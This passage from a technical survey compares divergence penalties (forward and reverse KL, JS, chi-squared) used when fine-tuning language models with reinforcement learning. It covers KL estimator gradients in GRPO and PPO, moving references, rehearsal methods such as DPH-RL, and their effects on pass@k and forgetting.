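| Method | Summaries: starting model | Summaries: preferred | Dialogue: starting model | Dialogue: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
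| DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |

The large gap between f-PO and DPO probably overstates the effect of the loss. Han and colleagues took the DPO and EXO figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. Kim and colleagues used the same dialogue data and base model, and their DPO model beat the preferred answers 48.5% of the time, compared with the 37% that Han and colleagues reported. Differences in the starting model and the judging could explain part of this discrepancy, but they could equally affect the comparison in the table.

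The gains were smaller on larger models. Han and colleagues compared their method with SimPO, which drops the reference model and uses average log-probability per token, on four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They adopted SimPO's margin and reported the best of several values of α. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than SimPO's, and the largest gain on Arena-Hard was from 23.4% to 28.2%. Because SimPO's margin has no reference model, these runs no longer fit the target from which Han and colleagues derived their method, so they test the shape of the loss, not a divergence to that target.

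## Computing the penalty while training a language model

Reinforcement learning has to estimate the divergence using text that a model samples, whereas training on stored preference pairs never requires such an estimate. Details of the estimate can change which divergence the training penalises.

### Whole responses and single tokens

Reverse KL is the easiest divergence to estimate. It is the average of log u over the policy's own responses, which training generates anyway. The ratio u is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum,

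log u = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log u_T,

where u_t is the policy's probability for token t, given the text so far, divided by the reference model's. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score arrives at the last token and each token carries its own share of the penalty, β log u_t.

The reverse KL between whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the reverse KLs between the two models' next-token distributions, with the preceding text sampled from the policy. Forward KL is a similar sum, but with the text sampled from the reference model. Most other divergences between whole responses aren't sums of per-token divergences. If the chi-squared divergence at each of 200 independent tokens is 0.01, the sum is 2, but the divergence between whole responses is 6.3. If the JS divergence at each token is 0.01, the sum is again 2, but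 the JS divergence between whole responses can't exceed 0.69.

A penalty on single tokens can therefore have a different optimum. Suppose a response is A or B followed by C or D, and the reference model writes all four combinations equally often. AD is wrong and earns a reward of 0, the other three earn 1, and β is 0.1.

| Penalty | AC | BC | BD | AD (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, whole response | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.00002 |
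| Reverse KL, each token alone | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.00002 |
| Forward KL, whole response | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.023 |
| Forward KL, summed over tokens | 0.239 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.012 |
| Forward KL, each token alone | 0.369 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.018 |

"Each token alone" means the update to a token includes only the penalty at that token. "Summed" means it also includes the penalties at later tokens, each computed given the text the policy has written up to that point.

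A penalty on the whole response keeps the three correct answers equally likely, as any strictly convex f requires. Updating each token using only its own penalty makes them unequal, even with reverse KL. After writing A, the policy must give D almost no probability, which adds log 2 to the divergence, but the update to the first token leaves this out. A and B therefore stay equally likely, and AC ends up twice as likely as BC. Including the later penalties corrects this for reverse KL, because their sum is then the divergence between whole responses. With forward KL, including them makes A too unlikely.

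### The gradient of the penalty

For whole responses, the gradient follows from the f-DPG calculation, with the reference model in place of the target:

∇D_f = E_π[f'(u)∇log π].

The gradient of the full objective is then

E_π[(r − βf'(u))∇log π],

so the right amount to subtract from a sampled response's reward is βf'(u). At the optimum, r − βf'(u) equals λ for every response that the policy can produce. Since the average of ∇log π over the policy's samples is zero, the expected update is zero too.

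Reverse KL is the only f-divergence for which one can instead subtract the divergence's sampled value, f(u)/u, whose average over the policy's responses is D_f. This works because, for reverse KL, f(u)/u is log u and f'(u) is log u + 1, and the extra constant has no effect on average.

### Why PPO became unstable with other penalties

Wang and colleagues added sampled values of several divergences to the reward for PPO. Training became unstable with forward KL and JS. PPO uses a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. They attribute the instability to the wide range of these penalties, which they say makes that prediction too hard. When u is 0.01, the reverse KL term is −4.6, while the JS term in their formula is 64 and the forward KL term is 460.

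The gradient formula shows another problem that even a perfect value function would not solve. A response that has become 100 times rarer than under the reference model should receive a bonus that makes it more likely again, and reverse KL provides one. Putting the forward KL value in the reward instead subtracts 460β, so training makes the response even rarer and the next penalty larger. The correct forward KL term, f'(u) = −1/u, would add 100β. The JS value also has the wrong sign for rare responses.

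To fix this, Wang and colleagues took the penalty out of the reward and minimised it as a separate loss term by ordinary gradient descent. On the film review task, this gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than keeping the penalty in the reward, for JS, forward KL and the α-divergences. But differentiating a sampled estimate can also cause problems, even for reverse KL.

### Three estimators of reverse KL

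Most training code uses one of three estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = log u + 1/u − 1

Suppose the policy gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The reverse KL is 0.0204. A single sample of k1 is either 0.223 or −0.182. These average to the right value, but each is far from it. A sample of k3 is either 0.023 or 0.018, which also average to the right value. A sample of k2 is either 0.025 or 0.017, and its average of 0.0208 is slightly biased. k3 is an excellent choice for measuring KL.

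A good estimate of a value need not have a good gradient. The average of an estimator k depends on the policy in two ways, through k itself and through the samples:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k∇log π].

Automatic differentiation of a loss computes only the first term, because it treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting k from the reward gives only the second term. The table shows what each choice penalises when the samples come from the current policy.

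| Estimator | Weight on ∇log π as a loss | Penalty applied as a loss | Penalty applied in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | None | Reverse KL |
| k2 | log u | Reverse KL | Not a divergence |
| k3 | 1 − 1/u | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

Using k1 as a loss only adds noise, because its gradient averages zero. k2 is the least accurate of the three estimators in large samples, but using it as a loss gives exactly the right gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that this gradient matches the one from using k1 in the reward.

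GRPO uses k3 as a loss, so its penalty has the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this regularisation incidental. The term 1/u − 1 in k3 has mean zero and is included only to reduce noise, so multiplying it by any number λ leaves the estimate of KL unbiased. But when the scaled estimate is used as a loss, it applies a forward KL penalty of strength λ, and no penalty when λ is zero. In a test with 100 options and known rewards, training with k3 as a loss converged to the optimum for forward KL instead of reverse KL.

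When the policy is close to the reference, the k3 weight 1 − 1/u and the k2 weight log u are almost equal. If a token has become 100 times rarer, the weight is −99 under k3 and −4.6 under k2. If it has become 100 times more likely, the weight is 0.99 under k3 and 4.6 under k2. GRPO's penalty therefore strongly resists dropping tokens that are likely under the reference model, but only weakly resists promoting tokens that are unlikely under it.

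A paper that reports a reverse KL penalty may therefore have used a different one. For example, the GRPO run with β = 0.1 in the earlier theorem-proving comparison may have used GRPO's standard loss. If so, its penalty was closer to forward KL, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the direction of the divergence than it seems.

One way to get the intended gradient is to add k3 to both the loss and the reward, because the 1/u terms then cancel and leave log u. Zhang and Ba instead multiply k3 by the policy's probability for the token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor always equals 1, but differentiating it supplies the missing term. Neither correction is enough when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Each sample then also needs a weight to correct for the difference, and Liu and colleagues note that common implementations leave out this weight.

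### GRPO's rescaled rewards

GRPO also changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward for a given β. It divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that with rewards of 0 or 1, this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This multiplies the reward gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 10 for one with a 1% success rate. The penalty in the loss doesn't change, so relative to the reward it is about five times weaker on the harder prompt.

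Moving the penalty into the reward before this rescaling creates a worse problem. When every answer in a group is correct, the only differences in reward come from the KL term, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them to unit standard deviation however small β is. Yao and colleagues therefore add the penalty after the rescaling. For each token, they multiply β by the sum of log u_t from that token to the end of the response, then subtract the result from the token's weight. This gives the full gradient for reverse KL. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics. In the main test with the larger model, their method raised pass@16 and kept entropy higher and drift lower than the usual KL loss did.

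### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos tested the estimators by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problem set. The model moved furthest from the reference for the same reward when they used k1 as a loss. At β = 0.001, using k3 as a loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL. This is probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal.

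The choice mattered more when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL, with the two models starting far apart. Using k3 as a loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily. A gradient that also included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

In a broader test, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β between 0.05 and 1. It sampled fresh responses for every update and did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

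| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, best scores |
| k3 as a loss | Stable, lower scores |
| k1 as a loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the algebra. Subtracting forward KL from the penalty encourages the policy to drop text that the reference model produces, and the encouragement grows as that text becomes rarer. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, and the bias comes from this subtracted term.

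At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward gave higher scores than using k3 as a loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions with Qwen, and 16% and 4% with Llama. Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. The advice is sensible, but the scores are weak support for it. The two configurations apply different penalties, so the same β may not restrain the model equally under both. Scores also rose as β fell, so whichever configuration restrained the model less had an advantage. The Qwen model trained with k3 did stay closer to the reference in forward KL. Comparing the configurations over many values of β, at matched divergence, would show whether the gains came from correct gradients or weaker restraint.

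In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. The penalty helped more when the samples were out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles in an asynchronous system, where the policy keeps changing while older versions of it are still generating responses. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, at a β of only 0.005.

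Zhang and Ba disagree that the penalty should cover the whole response. They argue that reasoning models produce long texts and have reliable rewards, so penalizing each token for all later divergence does not help. Their evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier algorithm with a whole-response penalty and an averaged reference, reached 10.6% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with an averaged reference. Because WARP is a separate algorithm, the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main comparison and to 4,096 in the code and asynchronous tests. The sum of log ratios becomes noisier as responses get longer, so each finding could hold in its own setting.

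Noise in the KL estimate may matter as much as the direction of the KL. Zhang and Ba also computed the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely next tokens and sampled only one token from the rest of the vocabulary. With forward KL, this raised accuracy to 42.3%, from 34.8% with k3 as a loss. Both have the same gradient on average, so the improvement probably came from less noise. With reverse KL, the same technique reached only 36.4%, but adding a term that moves probability towards less likely tokens raised this to 42.5%. Most of forward KL's advantage here therefore seems to come from keeping entropy higher, which other methods can also do.

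### Sampling from the reference model in advance

Forward KL is an average over the reference model's responses, so there is a more direct way to estimate it. Before training starts, the reference model writes responses to the training prompts. During training, the policy minimises

−β log π(y|x)

on these stored responses, alongside the usual reward objective. This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own text, and Lambert gives the standard proof that such training minimises forward KL to whatever distribution produced the data.

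The method gives the forward KL between whole responses without computing density ratios, which can overflow, or keeping the reference model in memory. It also detects when the policy has almost stopped writing a response that the reference model produces, which the policy's own samples miss. A response with a reference probability of 0.1 appears about 51 times among 512 stored responses, however rarely the policy writes it.

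For other divergences, the gradient from stored responses is E_{π_ref}[u f'(u)∇log π]. The weight u f'(u) is constant only for forward KL, up to the usual freedom in f, so extreme ratios are again a problem for the others. A fixed pool also covers only its own prompts, and overfitting is again a risk. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes DPH-RL, a method that relies on stored responses of this kind.

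### References that move

Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference limits how far the policy can move from that reference. Some methods update the reference to follow the policy during training, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes.

Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. Each update sets the reference's weights to η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's weights. The best setting in their search-engine tests was η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps, so the average reaches back about 1,000 steps. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with a moving reference and 50.3% with ordinary GRPO. Pass@16 also improved, so the gain did not come with a loss of variety. The average takes no extra memory, because it replaces the fixed reference.

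The alternative is to replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. Under reverse KL, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it. After i such rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(i·r/β), the same as if β had been i times smaller from the start. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence with a learned reward model. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by i in round i did better than a fixed β but worse than resetting the reference. The paper explains that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous round, while a weaker penalty to the original model does not.

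Resets weaken the guarantees of other penalties. After three rounds, the earlier chi-squared cap of 11 on the density ratio rises to 11³, or 1,331, relative to the original model, so it provides correspondingly less protection against overrated rare responses.

### From the reference model to the sampling policy

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual argument for training reasoning models without a penalty to the reference is that the penalty is needlessly conservative when a model has to learn long chains of reasoning. Dropping it also saves memory and computation. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe sets β to zero. However, Zhang and Ba found they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's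 weights.

The main concern in these recipes is drift from the sampling policy μ, the version of the model that generated the current batch. The policy being trained differs from μ because it changes as it learns from the batch, and because the fast software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) lists this second mismatch as a source of instability. Long tasks make drift worse. In TMax, instability increased once an agent took more than ten turns and did not occur below five.

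PPO and GRPO control drift by clipping. Once the ratio π/μ for a token leaves a fixed range, typically about 0.8 to 1.2, they ignore updates that would push it further. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio measures change poorly. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, even though almost no probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percentage points of probability to other tokens, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range.

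DPPO, the method of Qi and colleagues, uses the absolute difference between the probabilities that π and μ give the sampled token. This is the total variation distance if we divide the vocabulary into that token and everything else. Total variation is a poor penalty for gradient descent because its slope doesn't depend on the size of the mismatch, but DPPO uses it only to choose which updates to skip. Qi and colleagues report faster and more stable training than with GRPO.

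Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the cut-off with a smooth penalty on the squared difference. An update that increases the difference has half its normal strength when the difference is half the limit, and reverses direction beyond the limit. An earlier method, SPO, divides the squared difference by μ, which makes it a weighted chi-squared penalty. The force of SPO's penalty on rare tokens is unbounded, so it can hold back tokens that might start a better solution. The newer penalty's force is bounded. Yao, Zhou and colleagues found in their tests that ordinary KL and total variation penalties also did worse than the newer penalty, and they attribute this to gradients that again depend on the ratio.

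Limiting drift from the sampling policy doesn't keep a model near its starting point, because the sampling policy also changes during training. The formulas for the optimal policy don't apply, and the original model influences the result only as the starting point for training. That influence can still be considerable. Lambert cites evidence that, among policies that solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find ones closer in KL to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, and that these policies lose less of the original model's abilities.

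## Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check answers, researchers can determine exactly which problems a model solves and how many attempts it needs. Reinforcement learning on such tasks usually raises pass@1, but pass@k for larger k often rises much less and sometimes falls below the starting model's.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions about databases by writing SQL queries, using the Bird benchmark. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the starting model got 42.4% of the test questions right. It solved 75.0% at least once in 16 sampled attempts (pass@16). After training with GRPO and no KL penalty, the greedy score rose to 58.5%, but pass@16 fell to 67.7%. Even with 256 attempts, the trained model levelled off at about 75%, which the starting model had reached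 with 16.

The pattern has exceptions. In mathematics, GRPO raised the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.4% to 67.7%, although the score fell on both sets of AIME competition problems. Yao and colleagues found that pass@16 rose on all six of their mathematics benchmarks when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without a penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the loss of variety with β set to zero, so the loss does not require a KL penalty.

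When rewards are 0 or 1, the optimal policy under any f-divergence penalty succeeds at least as often as the reference model on every training prompt, so its pass@k is at least as high. If a trained model's pass@k falls below the reference model's, the cause must be something the formulas for the optimal policy leave out, such as unfinished training, or shared weights that let learning on one problem damage performance on another.

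### Rehearsing what the model already knows

Li and colleagues designed diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning (DPH-RL) to prevent this damage. It works in four steps.

1. Before training, the starting model answers every training question eight times.
2. Questions with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) count as mastered, and the rest as hard.
3. The starting model answers each mastered question once more. If the answer is correct, the algorithm stores it. Otherwise the question joins the hard set or drops out.
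4. During training, hard questions carry the usual reward and no penalty. Mastered questions carry no reward, only a divergence from the starting model, computed on the stored answers and multiplied by a weight η.

Each update uses 2,048 new answers to hard questions and 256 stored answers.

With forward KL, the last step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Li and colleagues describe it as a form of experience replay, a technique that mixes past data into training to prevent forgetting. Because every stored answer is correct, the loss also pushes up the success rate on mastered questions.

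Forward KL raises the log-probability of each stored answer with a constant weight of 1. The JS weight is ½u log((1 + u)/(2u)), which starts at zero, peaks at 0.12 when the answer is a third as likely as at the start, and drops to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. JS therefore needs a larger η to have a similar effect, and the main runs used η = 0.2 for JS and 0.01 for forward KL.

### Results on SQL and mathematics

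The table gives the results for Llama after training on Bird. Spider is a second SQL benchmark with different databases. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The reverse KL run is DAPO with a reverse KL penalty of weight 0.01.

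| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

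On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL are practically tied. The best JS run has the highest greedy score but trails the starting model by 2.6 points at pass@16. Li and colleagues' claim that DPH-RL surpasses the starting model holds at pass@8, where JS scores 70.5% and the starting model 68.8%.

The large differences appear on tasks outside the training data. The forward KL model keeps more of its ability on Spider and all of its average score in mathematics, while the reverse KL model loses 12 points in mathematics. The reverse KL model also ends up 4 points below DAPO there, which is odd because its run differs from DAPO's only by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues think reverse KL concentrates the model too much on the training task. Nothing in the formulas for the optimal policy suggests this, and the mathematics scores have no error bars. The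 researchers ran each SQL method three times and selected models by their pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are probably a little high for every method.

With a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, DPH-RL beat the starting model at pass@16 on Bird, scoring 80.8% with forward KL and 81.9% with JS. The starting model scored 79.8% and GRPO scored 78.8%. There was no reverse KL run at this size.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The next table shows single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, both averaged over seven benchmarks.

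| Training | Llama, single attempt | Llama, pass@k | Qwen, single attempt | Qwen, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

DPH-RL again does best, but the evidence from Qwen is weak. Forward KL's 2.4-point lead over reverse KL at pass@k comes entirely from the two AIME benchmarks, which have 30 problems each. The forward KL model solved two more problems on one and three more on the other, and the differences on the remaining five benchmarks cancel out.

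A smaller experiment measured variety more directly. Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix of styles.

### How many questions to rehearse

Li and colleagues tested the split by varying how many correct answers a question needed to count as mastered. All the runs used JS. In the last row, both the reward and the penalty applied to every question.

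| Correct answers needed | Mastered questions | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| No split | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

The run without a split has the highest pass@16 on both benchmarks, and it is the only Llama run that beats the starting model at pass@16 on Bird. But its greedy score is lower than plain GRPO's. Variety can therefore be preserved without the split. The split mainly improves greedy accuracy, because it lets the model learn hard questions without a penalty.

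Li and colleagues recommend the strictest threshold, partly because when the model answers a question correctly only once in eight attempts, the stored answer is unrepresentative. The model can also raise its reward on such a question by copying the stored answer. Only 8% of the questions count as mastered under the strictest threshold, but that run stored all eight answers to each, for a total of 5,536, more than twice as many as the run with a threshold of six. The number of mastered questions is therefore a poor guide to how much rehearsal each run received.

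### Two ablations with opposite results

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL using a penalty that applies to every prompt, uses the policy's own samples and includes each token's effect on later ones. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL did better than forward KL on mathematics. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

When both directions used k3-type estimators, pass@16 averaged 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL over six benchmarks. Reverse KL scored higher on five of them but lower on AIME 2025, with 11.8% against 18.9%. Yao and colleagues also tried centring the penalty by subtracting a rough average from it. The averages then fell to 47.9% for reverse KL and 46.4% for forward KL, so centring lowered the reverse KL average about as much as switching to forward KL had. All four averages were above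 the starting model's 36.2%, so these results don't show a penalty preventing a fall in pass@16.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that forward KL did better, but their penalty doesn't involve the starting model. They wanted to protect unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can begin a new line of reasoning. At each position, their method makes a filtered copy of the current policy by deleting tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescaling the rest. It then penalises the forward KL, KL(copy‖π), at the small share of positions where the policy sampled a very unlikely token that survived the filter, in an answer with a below-average reward.

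With Qwen3-14B-Base, the method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Replacing forward KL with reverse KL made the results clearly worse.

This comparison is weak evidence about penalties to a reference model. If π gives the tokens that pass the filter a total probability of S, then KL(copy‖π) equals −log S. Minimising it moves probability from the deleted tokens to all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so it doesn't favour "wait" over a more common word. The reverse KL is infinite because the copy gives the deleted tokens zero probability. Any usable version has to approximate it, and the poor result may be due to the quality of that approximation.

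### Learning a second task without forgetting the first

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests forgetting more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on everyday chat, using the mathematics-trained model as the reference. They compared forward and reverse KL, each applied either to all answers or only to correct ones.

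They also propose a variant called CoKL. The loss for training on stored correct answers equals the forward KL between the two models' distributions over correct answers, minus log q, where q is the policy's success rate. Minimizing this loss therefore preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers and also raises the success rate. CoKL removes the log q term, so it keeps only the first effect and leaves the success rate to the reward.

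In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept its full ability, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained on chat without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means it learned as much as that unpenalised model.

| Penalty | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
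| Reverse KL, correct answers | 48 | 87 | 5 | 102 | 4 | 89 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

Forward KL preserved much more mathematical ability than reverse KL in the two larger models. Removing wrong answers from the forward KL penalty made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from rehearsing the earlier model's text, whether or not it is correct. CoKL has a small advantage, mostly in chat.

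The score of −340 means the 4-billion-parameter model forgot far more with a reverse KL penalty than without one. Llama did the same after SQL training. The scale exaggerates the loss if training without a penalty did little damage, and the run may have been unstable. Still, two groups have seen a nominal reverse KL penalty increase forgetting, and neither result has a good explanation.

### KL against JS in longer training

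Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, compared KL and JS penalties in GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Across four benchmarks per model, KL gave higher accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and JS in three. With either penalty, accuracy could drop abruptly late in training after a long period of improvement.

The paper attributes such failures to the loss of solution strategies. It proves that if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β, the optimal policy under either penalty uses that strategy almost exclusively. The proof treats each strategy's reward as fixed. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the model can only change how often it uses each method, it maximizes its reward by always using the first. But if it can also learn to avoid the wrong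 answers within each method, it can reach a perfect score while still using the second method for 36% of its answers.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model hints for four different methods on each training question. It also adds a term that stops the correct answers under one hint from gaining probability much faster than those under the others. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline. The hints alone brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from the balancing term, which aims to preserve whole methods.

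### What could explain the gains

In DPH-RL with a split, the divergence and the reward never apply to the same question. If a model could learn each question separately and had enough stored answers, the choice of f would make no difference. Even when a penalty and a right-or-wrong reward apply to the same question, f doesn't change the optimal mix of correct answers, as shown earlier. Any benefit from a particular f must therefore depend on shared weights, on how training estimates the divergence, or on stopping training early.

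In the SQL experiment, rehearsing stored answers preserved mathematical ability even though all of the answers were SQL queries, so shared weights clearly matter. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) shows that interference also occurs within a single task, by tracking questions that a model learns to answer correctly and later gets wrong in the same training run.

Some of the SQL runs help separate the effect of the split from that of the penalty. At η = 0.01, the JS penalty is so weak that the results mostly reflect the split alone. The α runs keep the same split, stored answers and η = 0.01, and change only the divergence.

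| Training | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no split or penalty | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Split, JS with η = 0.01 | 68.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Split, α = 0.2 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Split, α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| Split, α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Split, forward KL (α = 1) | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The split alone seems to account for about 4 of the 9 points that forward KL gains over DAPO on Spider, and for none of the gain on Bird. In mathematics, the run with α = 0.2 uses a divergence fairly close to reverse KL, yet it scores 9.5 points above the reverse KL baseline. Forward KL adds only another 3 points. Most of the gap between forward and reverse KL in mathematics therefore probably comes from differences between the methods other than the divergence.

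The steady rise in pass@16 from α = 0.2 to forward KL is the best evidence that the divergence itself matters, but the penalty also gets stronger along that range. For a stored answer that has become 100 times rarer, the pull towards its original probability has a weight of 0.08 at α = 0.2, 0.18 at α = 0.5, 0.49 at α = 0.8 and 1 under forward KL. Strengthening a penalty without changing its form also raises pass@16. Under JS, raising η from 0.01 to 0.2 increased it from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider. Running α = 0.2 with a larger η would show whether it can match forward KL.

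Rehearsal has stronger support. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying text generated by the original model while fine-tuning on a new task eliminated forgetting. It compares two losses on the replayed text, ordinary next-token prediction and the forward KL between the original and fine-tuned models' full next-token distributions. Forward KL worked slightly better. Both losses have the same average gradient on text that the original model wrote, so the difference probably comes from noise. Ordinary next-token prediction on the replayed text therefore provides nearly all of the benefit.

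The chat experiments with CoKL also suggest that rehearsal helps retention. Removing the loss on stored answers cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 75 to 4. This test is somewhat unfair because the remaining loss lowers the probability of the model's own correct answers. But rehearsing 16 prompts per update instead of 8 also improved retention substantially, while rehearsing 32 added little more.

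The way KL is estimated may explain part of the gap between forward and reverse KL. Li and colleagues followed the standard GRPO implementation for their reverse KL baseline. If that includes the usual k3 loss, the baseline in effect applied a token-level forward KL penalty. The main difference from DPH-RL would then be that the baseline's samples came from the policy, which rarely generates the answers it is forgetting. Noise in the estimate also matters, since Zhang and Ba found that forward KL worked much better when they computed most of each token's divergence exactly.

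The CoKL paper includes an experiment without estimation or rehearsal. It trains a small network on an artificial task with many correct actions per problem, computing the reward and every penalty exactly. Among runs with a success rate of about 96%, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than forward KL, reverse KL or JS, and stayed closer to their original proportions. All four penalties would preserve those proportions at the exact optimum, so the form of a penalty can matter solely because of shared weights or unfinished training. However, this result favours limiting the penalty to correct answers rather than either direction of KL.

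No published comparison yet separates the effect of KL direction from that of rehearsal in a language model. A suitable test would use the same mastered questions throughout and apply forward and reverse KL with correct gradients, estimating each once from stored answers and once from the policy's own samples. It would run each version at several values of η and compare pass@k at equal greedy accuracy.
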